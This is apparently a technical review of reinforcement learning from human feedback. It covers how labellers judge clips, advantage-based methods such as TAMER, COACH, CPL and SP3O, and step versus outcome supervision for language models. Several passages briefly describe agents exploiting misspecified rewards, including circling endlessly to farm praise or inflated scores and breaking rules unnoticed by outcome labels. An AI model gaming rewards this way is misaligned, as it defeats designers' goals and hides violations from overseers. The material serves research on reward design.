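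The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 46 in each group. Those who had watched the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had watched the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person from each of these two groups at random, the probability that the person who saw the crashes gave the more cautious answers is 31 percentage points higher than the probability of the reverse. The group without a video didn't differ significantly from either. The analysis used only answers that people were extremely confident about, so the effect on ordinary answers may differ.

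A designer might want labellers to hold these beliefs. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but labels that favour it could teach a clumsy driver to take it and go over the edge. They argue that labellers should ideally have in mind the best policy that training can produce from the available labels. They also prove that, in a simple setting with one-step clips and error-free labels, misjudging an action's long-run value by δ lowers the return by at most δ / (1 − γ). This guarantee is loose, since with γ = 0.99 an error of 1 could lower the return by up to 100.

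Their simulation tests the idea on a grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent acted at random some fraction of the time, and the simulated labellers assumed a value for that fraction, which could be right or wrong. The table gives the average return after training.

| Randomness labellers assumed | Agent 0% random | Agent 10% random | Agent 30% random | Agent 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
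| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Dandekar and colleagues emphasise that accurate beliefs generally gave the best results. But in the table, assuming the agent was perfect gave the best result when it was 10% random, and a result only 0.37 worse than the accurate belief when it was 30% random. Underestimating a perfect agent made the result at least 4.4 worse. Overestimating the agent was therefore usually the less harmful mistake on this grid, though it would become more harmful if falling off the cliff were worse.

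The researchers recommend telling labellers about the agent's known limits and regularly showing them its latest behaviour. That should make labellers' beliefs about the agent more accurate, but the standard behind the labels then changes during training. A labeller who chose "near" in the first week may have done so because the courier always went home at that stage, and the label becomes misleading once the courier has learned to deliver. Old labels would then need less weight, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

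### Whether labellers can recognise optimal play

The main objection to the regret model is that it seems to require too much of labellers, who must know the best possible continuation from every state in the clip. *SP3O* (2026) makes this objection and proposes an intermediate model, in which labellers need to understand only what tends to happen under the policy they are evaluating. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret model's assumption will hold less well where labellers have less expertise, but they point out that learning from demonstrations similarly assumes that people perform a task nearly optimally.

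Their delivery study partly answers this. They designed the map so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out, and regret still fitted the labels better than partial return. People don't need to calculate V∗ exactly for it to predict their choices, because a rough sense that the van is closer to the destination, or about to hit a sheep, would produce much the same labels.

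For the same reason, the study can't show that people recognise optimal play. On a small map with a visible goal, V∗ and "closer is better" nearly coincide. They would differ in a task where the right move looks like a retreat, as when the courier accepts a loss to reach a depot that the labeller has never heard of. That labeller might well choose "near", and an algorithm that assumes regret would then treat "near" as optimal. In Knox and colleagues' simulations, fitting the regret model to partial-return labels worked worse than fitting the partial-return model to regret labels, so assuming foresight that labellers lack can be the worse error.

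A weaker assumption is that people do look ahead, but with forecasts of their own. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue, which requires no special skill at imagining it correctly. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, build this into a formula. Their labellers compare

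bootstrapped return = G + V(last state)

where V is whatever the labeller believes the last state to be worth. It need not be the value under optimal play, or even be accurate. The aim is to separate what people want from what they mistakenly expect. This fits the delivery data in one respect, since participants gave the final state nearly full weight, but they also made some allowance for the start, which this formula leaves out.

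Designers should therefore decide how much foresight to assume in labellers based on the task. People can judge prospects reasonably well in three steps of a game they have just practised. They do much worse with computer tasks of 150 steps, where trained annotators who knew the outcome still agreed on the decisive mistake only 40% of the time. In tasks like that, it may be more realistic to ask labellers to judge only what a clip shows, provided that the designer trains them to do so and checks that they do.

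## When labels already contain foresight: learning advantages instead of rewards

Labellers who are told to judge only what a clip shows may still judge where its decisions lead. The standard procedure then fits its reward model as if their labels compared only the rewards within the clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what the model learns in that case in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

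The partial-return and regret models both sum some function g over the steps of each clip and apply the logistic curve to the difference between the sums. This g is the reward if labellers judge by partial return, and the optimal advantage A∗ if they judge by regret. The fitting step is the same in both cases, since it consists only of finding the g that best predicts the labels. A designer who fits a "reward model" to regret-based labels therefore gets an approximation of A∗, and then uses it as the reward in a reinforcement learning algorithm.

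### Why the best policy can survive the mistake

With perfect fitting, the courier's "rewards" become its advantages: −7 for "near", 0 for "far", 0 for "deliver" and −10 for "go home".

| Day | True return | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 | −7 |
| Far, deliver | 9 | 0 |
| Far, go home | −1 | −10 |

Every total is lower than the true return by 9, the value of the starting state. The ranking of the days doesn't change, so the courier still learns to go far and deliver.

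Knox and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and no action has more. If an agent treats advantages as rewards, the most it can collect from any state onward is therefore 0, which it gets by acting optimally. Every state then has the same value, so the agent gains nothing by accepting a lower score now for a better position later, and the action with the highest immediate score is the best one. The discount factor also stops mattering. With the true rewards, "far" is better only when γ is above 0.3, but with advantages it is better at any γ, scoring 0 against −7.

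Mistaking advantages for rewards can even speed up learning. Designers sometimes use reward shaping, which adds to each step's reward the change in an estimate of how promising the situation is, so that the agent gets useful feedback sooner. If the estimate is V∗ and nothing depends on chance, the shaped reward is r + V∗(s′) − V∗(s), which is the advantage. For "far" it is −1 + 10 − 9 = 0. On 100 small grid tasks, a standard algorithm called Q-learning learned faster from advantages fitted to 100,000 simulated regret-based labels than from the true reward. This may partly explain why the standard procedure works so well with a preference model that describes people poorly.

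But if the scores are advantages, reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because the agent can act greedily, taking the action with the highest learned score in each state. The published version of the paper, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), adds that greedy choice outperformed every variant with a reinforcement learning step in the same test.

Developers usually train chatbots as if the conversation ended after each response, which amounts to setting γ to 0. This is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward, because a response affects what the user writes next. But by the same argument, if labellers already consider where a response will lead, the score is an advantage and ignoring later turns is correct. This is only an interpretation, since Knox and colleagues didn't test whether people who compare chatbot responses look ahead.

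### When the learned advantages are slightly wrong

The proof requires the best action in every state to score exactly 0, and a fitted function won't meet that requirement. Comparisons of equally long clips can't determine whether a constant has been added to every score. The constant affects an agent that adds up scores over time, but not a greedy agent, because it doesn't change which action scores highest.

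Suppose the courier has a third option at the depot, which is to circle the block and come back for a reward of −1. The advantage of circling is also −1, because the courier can still deliver afterwards. Now suppose every learned score is 1.1 too high, so that "deliver" scores 1.1 and circling scores 0.1. The greedy courier still delivers, but a courier that maximises the undiscounted total circles forever, because delivering ends the day and each circle adds another 0.1. Discounting fixes this only if γ is below about 0.91. With γ = 0.99, endless circling is worth 10, compared with 1.1 for delivering.

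An error in the other direction gives every loop a negative score, so the agent tries to end the episode even in a task where it should keep going, such as a patrol.

Knox and colleagues compared greedy choice with reinforcement learning in 1,080 runs on 90 tiny grids, using simulated regret-based labels. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the best loop had a positive or negative total and whether the optimal policy ever ended the task. The paper's table of predictions lists the winners the other way round from its own explanation, apparently by mistake. The small number of differences isn't very reassuring, because these grids had at most ten cells. A larger task contains many more loops, and just one with a positive total is enough to trap the agent.

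One familiar remedy is to include clips that run past the end of an attempt. On 30 larger grids, these clips moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way, and reinforcement learning did much better with them.

Another remedy is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores in that state. On the 90 tiny grids, this removed every difference between the two methods. The subtraction is safe only if labellers judge by regret. If the labels reflect the courier's rewards instead, it turns 2 and −1 at the start into 0 and −3, and 10 and 0 at the depot into 0 and −10. "Far, deliver" then totals −3, and the courier stays nearby. Knox and colleagues advise against the subtraction for this reason.

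### Treating praise as a long-run judgement

TAMER, which dates from 2009, used foresight in human feedback deliberately. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key to praise it and another to criticise it. The system learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback, and the agent follows it greedily:

chosen action = the a with the highest Ĥ(s, a)

Because people react late, TAMER spreads each key press over the last few steps. It has no other way of connecting an action with its consequences, so the trainer has to praise "far" at the moment the courier chooses it. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, concede that this forces the trainer to "micromanage" the agent. The trainer can convey what to do in each state but not the purpose of the task.

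Adding up the predicted feedback over time, as with any other reward, fails. Knox and Stone showed why in an earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. People praise more than they criticise. In previous experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive feedback than negative, including some whose agents played Tetris very badly. So the agent can probably find a loop with a positive total, which the researchers call a "positive circuit". At γ = 0.99, repeating a loop that earns 0.5 per step is worth about 50, possibly more than any route to the goal.

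They took models of the feedback from 19 people who had used TAMER to teach a simulated car to climb out of a valley, and trained new agents on each model with different discount factors. At γ = 1, the car never reached the top in the 400 steps allowed with any of the 19 models, which is the worst possible result. At γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of them. The agents collected more predicted praise as they got worse at the task.

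Those trainers had been teaching a myopic agent, so they may have adapted their feedback to it. To check, Knox and Stone had 42 people train agents in a 30-cell maze, with each person's agent using one of five discount factors (γ) from the start. Agents reached the goal less often as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was clear even with so few people (p = 0.0006), but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not. The learned feedback contained a positive circuit for 35 of the 42 trainers.

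The later study found a way round the problem. Knox and Stone changed the maze so that reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start without ending the task. The goal then no longer cuts off the supply of praise, and an agent that reaches it can collect more on the next round. Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, picks the action with the highest

Ĥ(s, a) + γ × the expected value of the next state

In this version, agents generally did well at every discount factor below 1, including 0.99. But the maze was small enough for the algorithm to update the value of every cell about 40 times per move. When it mostly updated cells near the agent, as algorithms for large tasks usually have to, performance dropped again.

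### Praise that depends on how the agent behaves now

TAMER assumes that a trainer gives the same feedback on an action whatever the agent usually does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a goal without crossing certain cells. Participants first saw a dog that was bad, alright or good at the task. In the final round, every dog took the same alright route, and participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

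The researchers conclude that people judge actions against the agent's current behaviour, and that the advantage A_π is a good model of their feedback. The evidence supports the first conclusion well but the second less well, because people criticised a dog that merely repeated its usual route, even though its advantage was about 0.

Their algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback f in place of an estimated advantage. After each action it adjusts the policy's parameters θ by

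Δθ = learning rate × f × the gradient of log π(a | s)

Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. If f equals A_π on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve.

For the courier, the right feedback on "near" changes sign during training. If the courier always goes to the depot and then home, its day is worth −1, and switching to "near" should get +3. Once it always delivers, its day is worth 9, and "near" should get −7. A trainer can therefore reward an intermediate improvement and later punish the same action. Praise for "far" also falls to 0 once the courier always goes far and delivers, so the trainer can stop giving it. TAMER would treat the silence or the change of sign as a correction to a fixed score.

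MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that combined skills, and it tended to forget what it had learned earlier. In one scenario, the robot learned to stay put after receiving many rapid rewards. When it later stayed put correctly but received only one reward, TAMER lowered its estimate for staying, and the robot drove off. These results are encouraging but informal, since the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how the algorithm would use each signal.

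*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) uses key presses worth −1, 0 or 1 as the feedback in the same update, so the trainer sets the direction of each change but not its size. COACH can also apply each signal to a series of earlier actions, with less weight on older ones. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of this method converges when feedback equals A_π. Later advantages average to zero under the current policy, so crediting them to earlier actions adds no bias.

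The trainer needs an accurate picture of what the agent currently does, but doesn't need to know the best way to do the task. They can get that picture only by watching the agent, and they have to keep revising it as the agent learns.

### From comparisons straight to a policy

Contrastive preference learning, or CPL, starts from comparisons of clips and assumes that labellers judge by regret. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid learning advantages separately by using a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. If α sets the size of that bonus, the optimal policy satisfies

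A∗(s, a) = α log π∗(a | s)

Better actions are more probable, and the logarithm of the probability measures how much better. Substituting this into the regret model gives each clip a score that depends only on the policy:

score of a clip = the sum of γᵗ α log π(a_t | s_t) over its steps

The logistic curve turns the difference between two scores into a predicted choice, and CPL adjusts π until these predictions match the labels. CPL has no reward model and no reinforcement learning step. With α = 1, the courier's policy ends up choosing "far" 99.9% of the time, because the logarithms of 0.999 and 0.001 differ by about 7, the same as the gap in advantage.

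This also removes the undetermined constant, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. Adding 1.1 to every log-probability at the depot would make the probabilities there sum to about 3. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited labels that follow the regret model. With fewer labels, CPL still learns the optimal policy for some reward function, though perhaps not the labeller's.

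When data are limited, many policies fit the labels equally well, including some that favour actions no clip contains. To counter this, CPL gives the losing clip's score less weight in the loss, which favours policies that stick to actions in the data.

The main tests used six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with 64-step clips from mediocre agents and simulated labels based on regret. CPL's chief competitor, P-IQL, fitted a reward model to these labels and then ran reinforcement learning, which is the mistake Knox and colleagues describe. With 10,000 comparisons, CPL did better on five of the six tasks when the agent had direct measurements of the scene. When the agent had only camera images, the two methods were about equal on most tasks, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with P-IQL's 16.5, and used less than a quarter of the parameters.

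CPL's lead on images grew when the researchers compared every clip with every other. For 2,500 clips that makes about 3.1 million pairs, far more than people could label. The labels also came from an agent that already succeeded every time, so the tests show what CPL can do with an expert labeller.

Hejna and colleagues also used small sets of real human labels for two simulated robots. They first trained a model to predict preferences between whole clips, then used it to label many more pairs. The last column shows Preference Transformer, another method that learns a reward model. Higher scores are better.

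| Robot and data | Human labels | CPL | P-IQL | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, with expert data | 100 | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| Walker, with expert data | 100 | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
| Hopper, replayed training data | 500 | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Walker, replayed training data | 500 | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |

CPL's poor result in the last row may be due to the labels. One person produced them by following rules set in advance, so they may not have reflected regret. If so, the result shows how much CPL depends on its assumption about labellers. The designer also has to know how heavily labellers discount the future, which the researchers admit would be hard to communicate.

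Direct preference optimisation, which developers use to fine-tune language models without a reward model, is the special case of CPL in which both clips are one step long and start in the same state. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the general version because of the same doubts about the partial-return model and the same difficulty with the reinforcement learning step.

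### Forecasting the agent instead of an expert

CPL's labellers have to recognise optimal play, whereas *SP3O* assumes only that they can forecast the agent they are watching. For a clip of L steps from policy π, the score is

score of a clip = discounted rewards before the last step + γ^(L−1) × Q_π(last state, last action)

and the logistic curve applies to the difference in scores as usual. The labeller's estimate of Q_π may be wrong by up to ν. Unlike partial return, this score counts where the clip ends. Unlike regret, it doesn't subtract the value of where the clip starts. If a labeller watches a courier that delivers half the time, the single step "far" scores 4 and "near" scores 2.

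SP3O also uses no reward model. It collects several answers for each pair of clips and estimates the difference in the clips' scores from the proportion of answers favouring each. It then makes the actions in the better clip more likely and those in the worse clip less likely, in proportion to the estimated difference. The paper proves that, if the forecasts are correct, the first such update is in a direction that improves the return of the whole task.

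Incorrect forecasts lead to a trade-off over clip length. If labellers watch N steps in total, then with probability 1 − δ the error in estimating the policy's value from clips is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

The first term grows with L because there are fewer clips when each one is longer. The second shrinks because forecasts about the more distant future count for less. At γ = 0.99, 96% of the labeller's forecasting error counts with 5-step clips and 61% with 50-step clips. In simulations with a running robot, the best clip length increased with the amount of labelling, as the formula predicts.

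On three simulated robots, *SP3O* compared its method with three others that don't use a reward model. In the longest attempts, at least one of SP3O's three clip lengths beat all of them on each robot. That comparison is somewhat generous to SP3O, because a designer wouldn't know the best length beforehand. More importantly, the simulated labeller used the rewards that the agent went on to collect, instead of forecasting them. A person watching a clip can't see those rewards.

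A language-model experiment on reducing toxic text tests the preference model even less, because a classifier compared single sentences by their toxicity alone, without regard to what came next. SP3O did better than an online version of direct preference optimisation in this experiment, which is evidence for using short clips but not that labellers can forecast.

The method also needs a very large number of labels. The robot experiments used 50 answers per pair and fresh pairs for each of 100 updates. With attempts of 1,000 steps and 50-step clips, that comes to about 4.5 million answers. The paper says SP3O suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggests using AI feedback or a learned preference model.

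### More expertise from labellers, less work for the agent

The same two actions should get quite different labels depending on the method. For each method, the table lists the number that feedback on a courier's first move is supposed to reflect if the courier chooses by coin toss at both decisions.

| Method | Quantity | Near | Far | What the labeller has to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure | Reward | 2 | −1 | What happens in the clip |
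| TAMER | Q∗ | 2 | 9 | How well things could go after each action |
| COACH | A_π | −1 | +1 | What the agent usually does, and how that turns out |
| CPL | A∗ | −7 | 0 | The best way to continue from each state |
| SP3O | Q_π | 2 | 4 | How this agent is likely to continue |

In every row but the first, "far" ranks first, so the algorithm no longer has to carry the value of a delivery back to the start. This also reduces the need for exploration. If a labeller who knows about the depot praises "far" as soon as the courier tries it, and later does the same for "deliver", the courier can learn the two decisions separately, without having to get both right by luck.

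A labeller who knows only what the courier has done so far can't provide this shortcut. Labels based on Q_π or A_π don't provide it either while the courier nearly always goes home from the depot, because "near" is then the correct answer. Those labels help only after someone has corrected the courier's second decision.

The other drawback, as with value functions, appears when the environment changes. Suppose roadworks cut off the depot, so that "far" now earns −1 and ends the day. The learned advantages are still higher for "far" (0 against −7) because they include the value of a depot the courier can no longer reach, and running reinforcement learning on them doesn't help.

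Treating the old advantages as rewards and planning again does help with some changes. If the only change is that the depot's loading door has jammed, a greedy courier still goes to the depot. A courier that plans again compares −7 for "near" with 0 − 10 = −10 for "far, go home", and correctly stays nearby. The reinforcement learning step that Knox and colleagues call wasteful is useful here because summing the advantages of the remaining actions still ranks the options correctly. This works as long as each remaining action leads where it used to.

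Knox and Stone found some evidence of the same difference with human trainers. In two further tests using the feedback from the continuing maze, agents with high discount factors performed better when the maze changed or when they started from unfamiliar cells. Their trainers had apparently conveyed the goal's location, while the trainers of myopic agents had conveyed a route.

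## Labelling steps or final outcomes in long tasks

Most of the agents discussed so far have been robots or game characters, and their labellers watched how they moved. A language model that solves a maths problem or operates a website instead leaves a written record of steps that labellers can check one at a time. The designer can ask them to judge whether the end result is good, which gives an outcome label, or whether each step is sound, which gives process labels. Outcome supervision means training on outcome labels, and process supervision means training on process labels.

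Suppose the courier goes to the depot and then home without delivering. An outcome label marks the whole day as a failure. Process labels can mark "far" as fine and "go home" as the mistake, so the algorithm doesn't have to infer which step caused the failure. But the labeller needs a standard for calling "far" fine, and current step labels follow two quite different ones.

### Is the step correct, or will it lead to success?

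Suppose a model has to solve x² + x = 0. It factorises the left side into x(x + 1) and then writes that, if x is not 0, dividing by x leaves x + 1 = 0. A labeller can confirm that this step is true without reading any further. But to get the right answer, the model still has to return to the case x = 0. If it does so 30% of the time, the step leads to success 30% of the time. A model that returned to that case more often would succeed more often from the same step.

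Deciding whether a step is correct is therefore a local judgement, while deciding whether it will lead to success requires a prediction about whoever continues the work. In the report's terms, this prediction is Q_π, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. The two can also differ in the other direction, since a wrong step can still lead to a right answer if the model later notices the mistake.

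Labelling rules often mix judgements about steps with judgements about final outcomes. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses a rule from 2022 under which annotators identify the first significant error, meaning a step that is incorrect or that rules out a correct solution unless the model revises it. Annotators can judge the first condition locally, but they must think ahead to judge the second.

Even standards that judge only the step itself can disagree. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a test set for models that judge steps, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. A true but unexplained step is therefore an error in *LeanPRM* but not in ProcessBench. *LeanPRM* gives this difference as the probable reason for most of its model's shortfall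 on ProcessBench, but doesn't test that explanation.

### PRM800K and its labellers

The classic collection of human step labels is PRM800K. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used it in *Let's Verify Step by Step* to train a process reward model, which predicts whether each step is correct. The collection contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to maths problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. They marked it positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise.

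Judging progress takes some foresight, but the instructions required little of it. A step could get the top mark even if it headed in the wrong direction, as long as that wasn't immediately obvious, because the researchers wanted the model to learn to recover from failed attempts. Labellers were to allow about 30 seconds for checking a step and mark it negative if they needed pencil and paper, so a correct step with a poor explanation got the same label as a false one.

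The labels weren't entirely independent of the outcome, because labellers saw the correct final answer, though not a worked solution. Seeing the answer could help them notice their own misunderstandings. They also stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues point out that this keeps the effort close to that of outcome labelling, because someone judging a solution without an answer to check against has to find the first mistake anyway.

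Judging one step at a time caused a problem early in the project. Labellers chose among several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had approved. It often got stuck in an endless series of neutral steps that were reasonable but made hardly any progress. The researchers then switched to complete solutions written in advance, mostly ones that had a wrong final answer but were rated highly by the current reward model.

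To test the result, they sampled many solutions to each problem, had a reward model pick one and checked its final answer. The process reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities it gives that each step is correct. The solution it picked had the right final answer for 78.2% of the test problems. On questions from recent science and maths exams, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

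The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller controlled comparison. Training on step labels gave better results than training on outcome labels at every amount of data. Part of the gap arose because checking only the final answer accepts solutions that reach it through wrong reasoning. But step labels still gave better results when the outcome labels came from the large process reward model, which caught such cases. That model also supplied the step labels, so the cleanest evidence for step labels comes from labels made by a model rather than by people.

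An earlier study of easier problems found little difference in final accuracy between supervising steps and supervising final outcomes. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the earlier study having fewer step labels. In their experiments, they used reward models only to choose among finished solutions. They didn't train a model to maximise the step scores, which is where reward hacking would appear.

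### Step labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) scores steps without human labellers, defining a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. According to *MM-PRM* (2025), the system samples several continuations from a partial solution and scores the latest step by the proportion that reach the correct answer. A program only has to check the final answers.

The resulting labels look like those in PRM800K, but they estimate Q_π for the model that wrote the continuations rather than whether the step is correct. A correct step gets a low score if that model can't finish the task from there, and a wrong step gets a high score if the model usually repairs it. Sampling also adds noise. If a step leads to success 20% of the time, eight continuations will all fail in 17% of cases, giving an estimated success rate of zero.

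Using these scores directly as rewards can also produce the wrong behaviour. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that an agent rewarded with Q_π at each step can settle on a bad policy. They also prove that using the advantage A_π as the reward instead avoids this problem for any policy π, if the advantages are accurate.

Suppose the courier can again circle the block at the depot for a reward of −1, and the continuations come from a courier that tosses a coin at both decisions and never circles. The depot is then worth 5, and circling has a Q_π of −1 + 5 = 4. A courier rewarded with Q_π collects 4 on every lap and can still collect 10 for delivering afterwards, so it circles for as long as the task allows. If it is rewarded with the advantage instead, each lap earns 4 − 5 = −1, so it has no reason to circle. Knox and colleagues had already shown that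 the optimal policy's advantages are safe to use as rewards. The newer proof extends this to any policy, so a designer can sample continuations from a mediocre model and still end up with the right goal.

### How much more data outcome labels need

One label per attempt seems far less informative than one label per step. The main theorem of Jia and colleagues puts a limit on the disadvantage. They start from recorded attempts labelled only with their total reward, and fit step rewards whose sums match the totals. Any algorithm that learns from recorded step rewards can then use the fitted ones. For a policy π, the error in the predicted return is at most proportional to

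T^(3/2) × √(C log(M/δ) / n)

Here T is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts and M is the number of candidate reward functions. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. C measures coverage:

C = the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often π takes the action there to how often the data show it

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with one state and two possible actions, and the data come from choosing actions at random. At each step, each action is taken in about half the attempts, so C is at most about 2. But any given sequence of 20 actions appears about once in a million attempts. The theorem is surprising because its bound depends on C rather than on how rare each full sequence is.

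It works because comparing attempts that pass through the same state can reveal errors in the fitted rewards. If the rewards put "far" 5 too high and "deliver" 5 too low, the total for "far, deliver" is still right. But the total for "far, go home" is 5 too high, and the fit corrects this if the data include both days. If "go home" were also 5 too low, the fit wouldn't correct the errors, but every day's total would still be right and the best policy wouldn't change.

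The theorem assumes that the outcome is a sum of step rewards, that each reward depends only on the current state and action, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. It also takes the data's coverage as given. If the courier in the data delivers on one day in 400, C is 400 for a policy that always delivers, and reducing C requires exploration.

Coverage is a much bigger problem for language models. When each token counts as an action, the state is usually the whole text so far, so two attempts that have diverged never reach the same state again, and neither can be used to check the other. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then essentially measures coverage of whole attempts. Their result is therefore more reassuring for an agent that keeps returning to the same web pages than for a long chain of reasoning. They also extend the result to comparisons between attempts,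 but the bound then grows exponentially with the largest possible return.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much recorded data outcome labels require. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, finding a policy within ε of the best one takes on the order of T⁴C/ε² attempts. Here C depends only on how well the data cover the best policy, because the algorithm is conservative about behaviour that the data don't support. They prove that the T⁴ is unavoidable, even in a deterministic task with good coverage. The corresponding limit for step rewards is T³, so doubling the length of the task multiplies the attempts required by 16 with outcome labels and by 8 with step rewards.

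Outcome labels compare better with step labels when we count labels instead of attempts. Labelling every step of T³ attempts takes T⁴ labels, the same order as outcome labelling needs. Step labels therefore reduce the number of attempts needed, but not necessarily the number of judgements. They are a good choice when most of the effort goes into producing or reading an attempt, and a poor one when each step needs its own careful check.

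Ren and Xie get the same dependence on T when labellers compare attempts, apart from constants that describe how labellers make those comparisons. These constants depend on the range of possible returns, which widens as tasks get longer.

### When outcomes stop being informative

All of this assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. A proof doesn't fit this assumption, because one wrong step makes the whole proof incorrect. Ren and Xie prove that for outcomes of this kind, the number of attempts can grow as 2ᵀ, even when C is at most 2.

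A combination lock with 20 two-way choices shows why. Only about one in a million random attempts opens it, and all the others carry the same label. Under Ren and Xie's bound, getting the expected shortfall in the success rate below one in eight requires at least 260,000 attempts. Step labels would reveal each correct choice separately. We could restore the sum by adding the history of choices to the state and giving a reward only at the end, but coverage would then fail because the data would hardly ever contain the state from which the lock opens.

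Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how far back outcomes can distinguish a good step from a bad one. Suppose the two lead to different mixtures of situations, and Δ² measures the difference. Later steps blur it, because different situations can lead to the same next one. If at most a fraction η survives each step, at most η^k Δ² is left after k steps, and detecting it takes at least roughly 1/(η^k Δ²) outcomes. With n outcomes, a learner can therefore look back at most about

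ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η) steps

With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million outcomes give usable information about steps up to about 110 before the end, and a thousand outcomes do so for steps up to 44 before the end. Doubling the number of outcomes extends this range by fewer than seven steps. Lowering η to 0.7 reduces the range for a million outcomes to 32 steps.

This analysis assumes that every step blurs the difference. If each situation has its own distinct successor, η is 1 and there is no such horizon. Emadi says the result doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues' result, because coverage in this setting worsens exponentially as tasks get longer.

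The limit matters less if the designer cares only about success. In the example with a million outcomes, a mistake 110 steps from the end changes a 50% chance of success by about 0.05 percentage points. Such mistakes still matter if there are many of them, or if the step is objectionable in itself. For example, an agent may break a rule and still complete its task, and outcome labels would not reveal the violation, however many were collected.

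Labelling some of the steps is a compromise between labelling every step and labelling only the final outcome. Each label gives the learner a nearer result to work back from, and Emadi proves that spacing the labels evenly is best when every step degrades the signal equally. Sampling more continuations from the same point helps less, because their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of continuations is at most as informative as ten independent ones.

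### Learning from outcomes while exploring

An agent that collects its own data has to create the coverage that these theorems assume recorded data already has. Chen, Jia and colleagues (*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) give an algorithm for this that requires on the order of T³/ε² attempts, multiplied by a measure of how hard it is to cover the behaviour of all policies with a single dataset. They scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1, so their T³ isn't comparable with the T⁴ above. The guarantee also holds for comparisons between attempts, with constants that depend on the preference model.

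They show that fitting a reward model first and then using it to explore can fail forever, because the agent may never leave the region where it learns nothing new. For example, a courier that has only done nearby jobs may keep doing only those. Their algorithm instead chooses rewards and values together, picking the combination that fits the data and gives the highest estimated value at the start of the task. The courier's data don't rule out a high reward for "deliver", so it goes to the depot to find out. The search takes too much computation to run exactly on large problems, although Chen and colleagues have a simpler version for deterministic tasks.

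Good coverage isn't always available, and without it, learning from outcomes alone can be hard even in a very short task. Chen and colleagues construct a family of two-step tasks in which the agent knows where every action leads and the reward depends on d features. About d²/ε² attempts are enough with step rewards, but the number needed grows exponentially with d when only outcomes are available.

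### Step-level credit for language agents

Recent work on language models mostly gets its step labels from programs and other models. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) generates correct and faulty chains of symbolic reasoning and labels each step by whether it is valid given the earlier steps. *LeanPRM* uses a proof checker, which is strict but not always right about the mathematics. In one of its examples, a sound step counts as an error because the formal version names a theorem in a form the software library doesn't accept.

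Tool use is harder to label with a program. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) asks models to rate each step of an attempt as +1, 0 or −1 after seeing the complete record, including how the attempt ended. A step earns +1 if it was correct given what the agent knew at the time and clearly brought the task closer to completion. Reasonable exploration with no clear benefit gets 0.

*PRO-Step* (2026) directly compares a model's labels with people's. Its agents search for documents and answer questions, and the language model QwQ-32B labels their steps. The research team labelled 50 attempts by the same criteria and agreed with the model on 84% of steps. Cohen's kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for searches. It was only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether a thought provided new and useful information. Agreement was therefore close to chance on the steps that most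 need judgement, despite the high overall rate.

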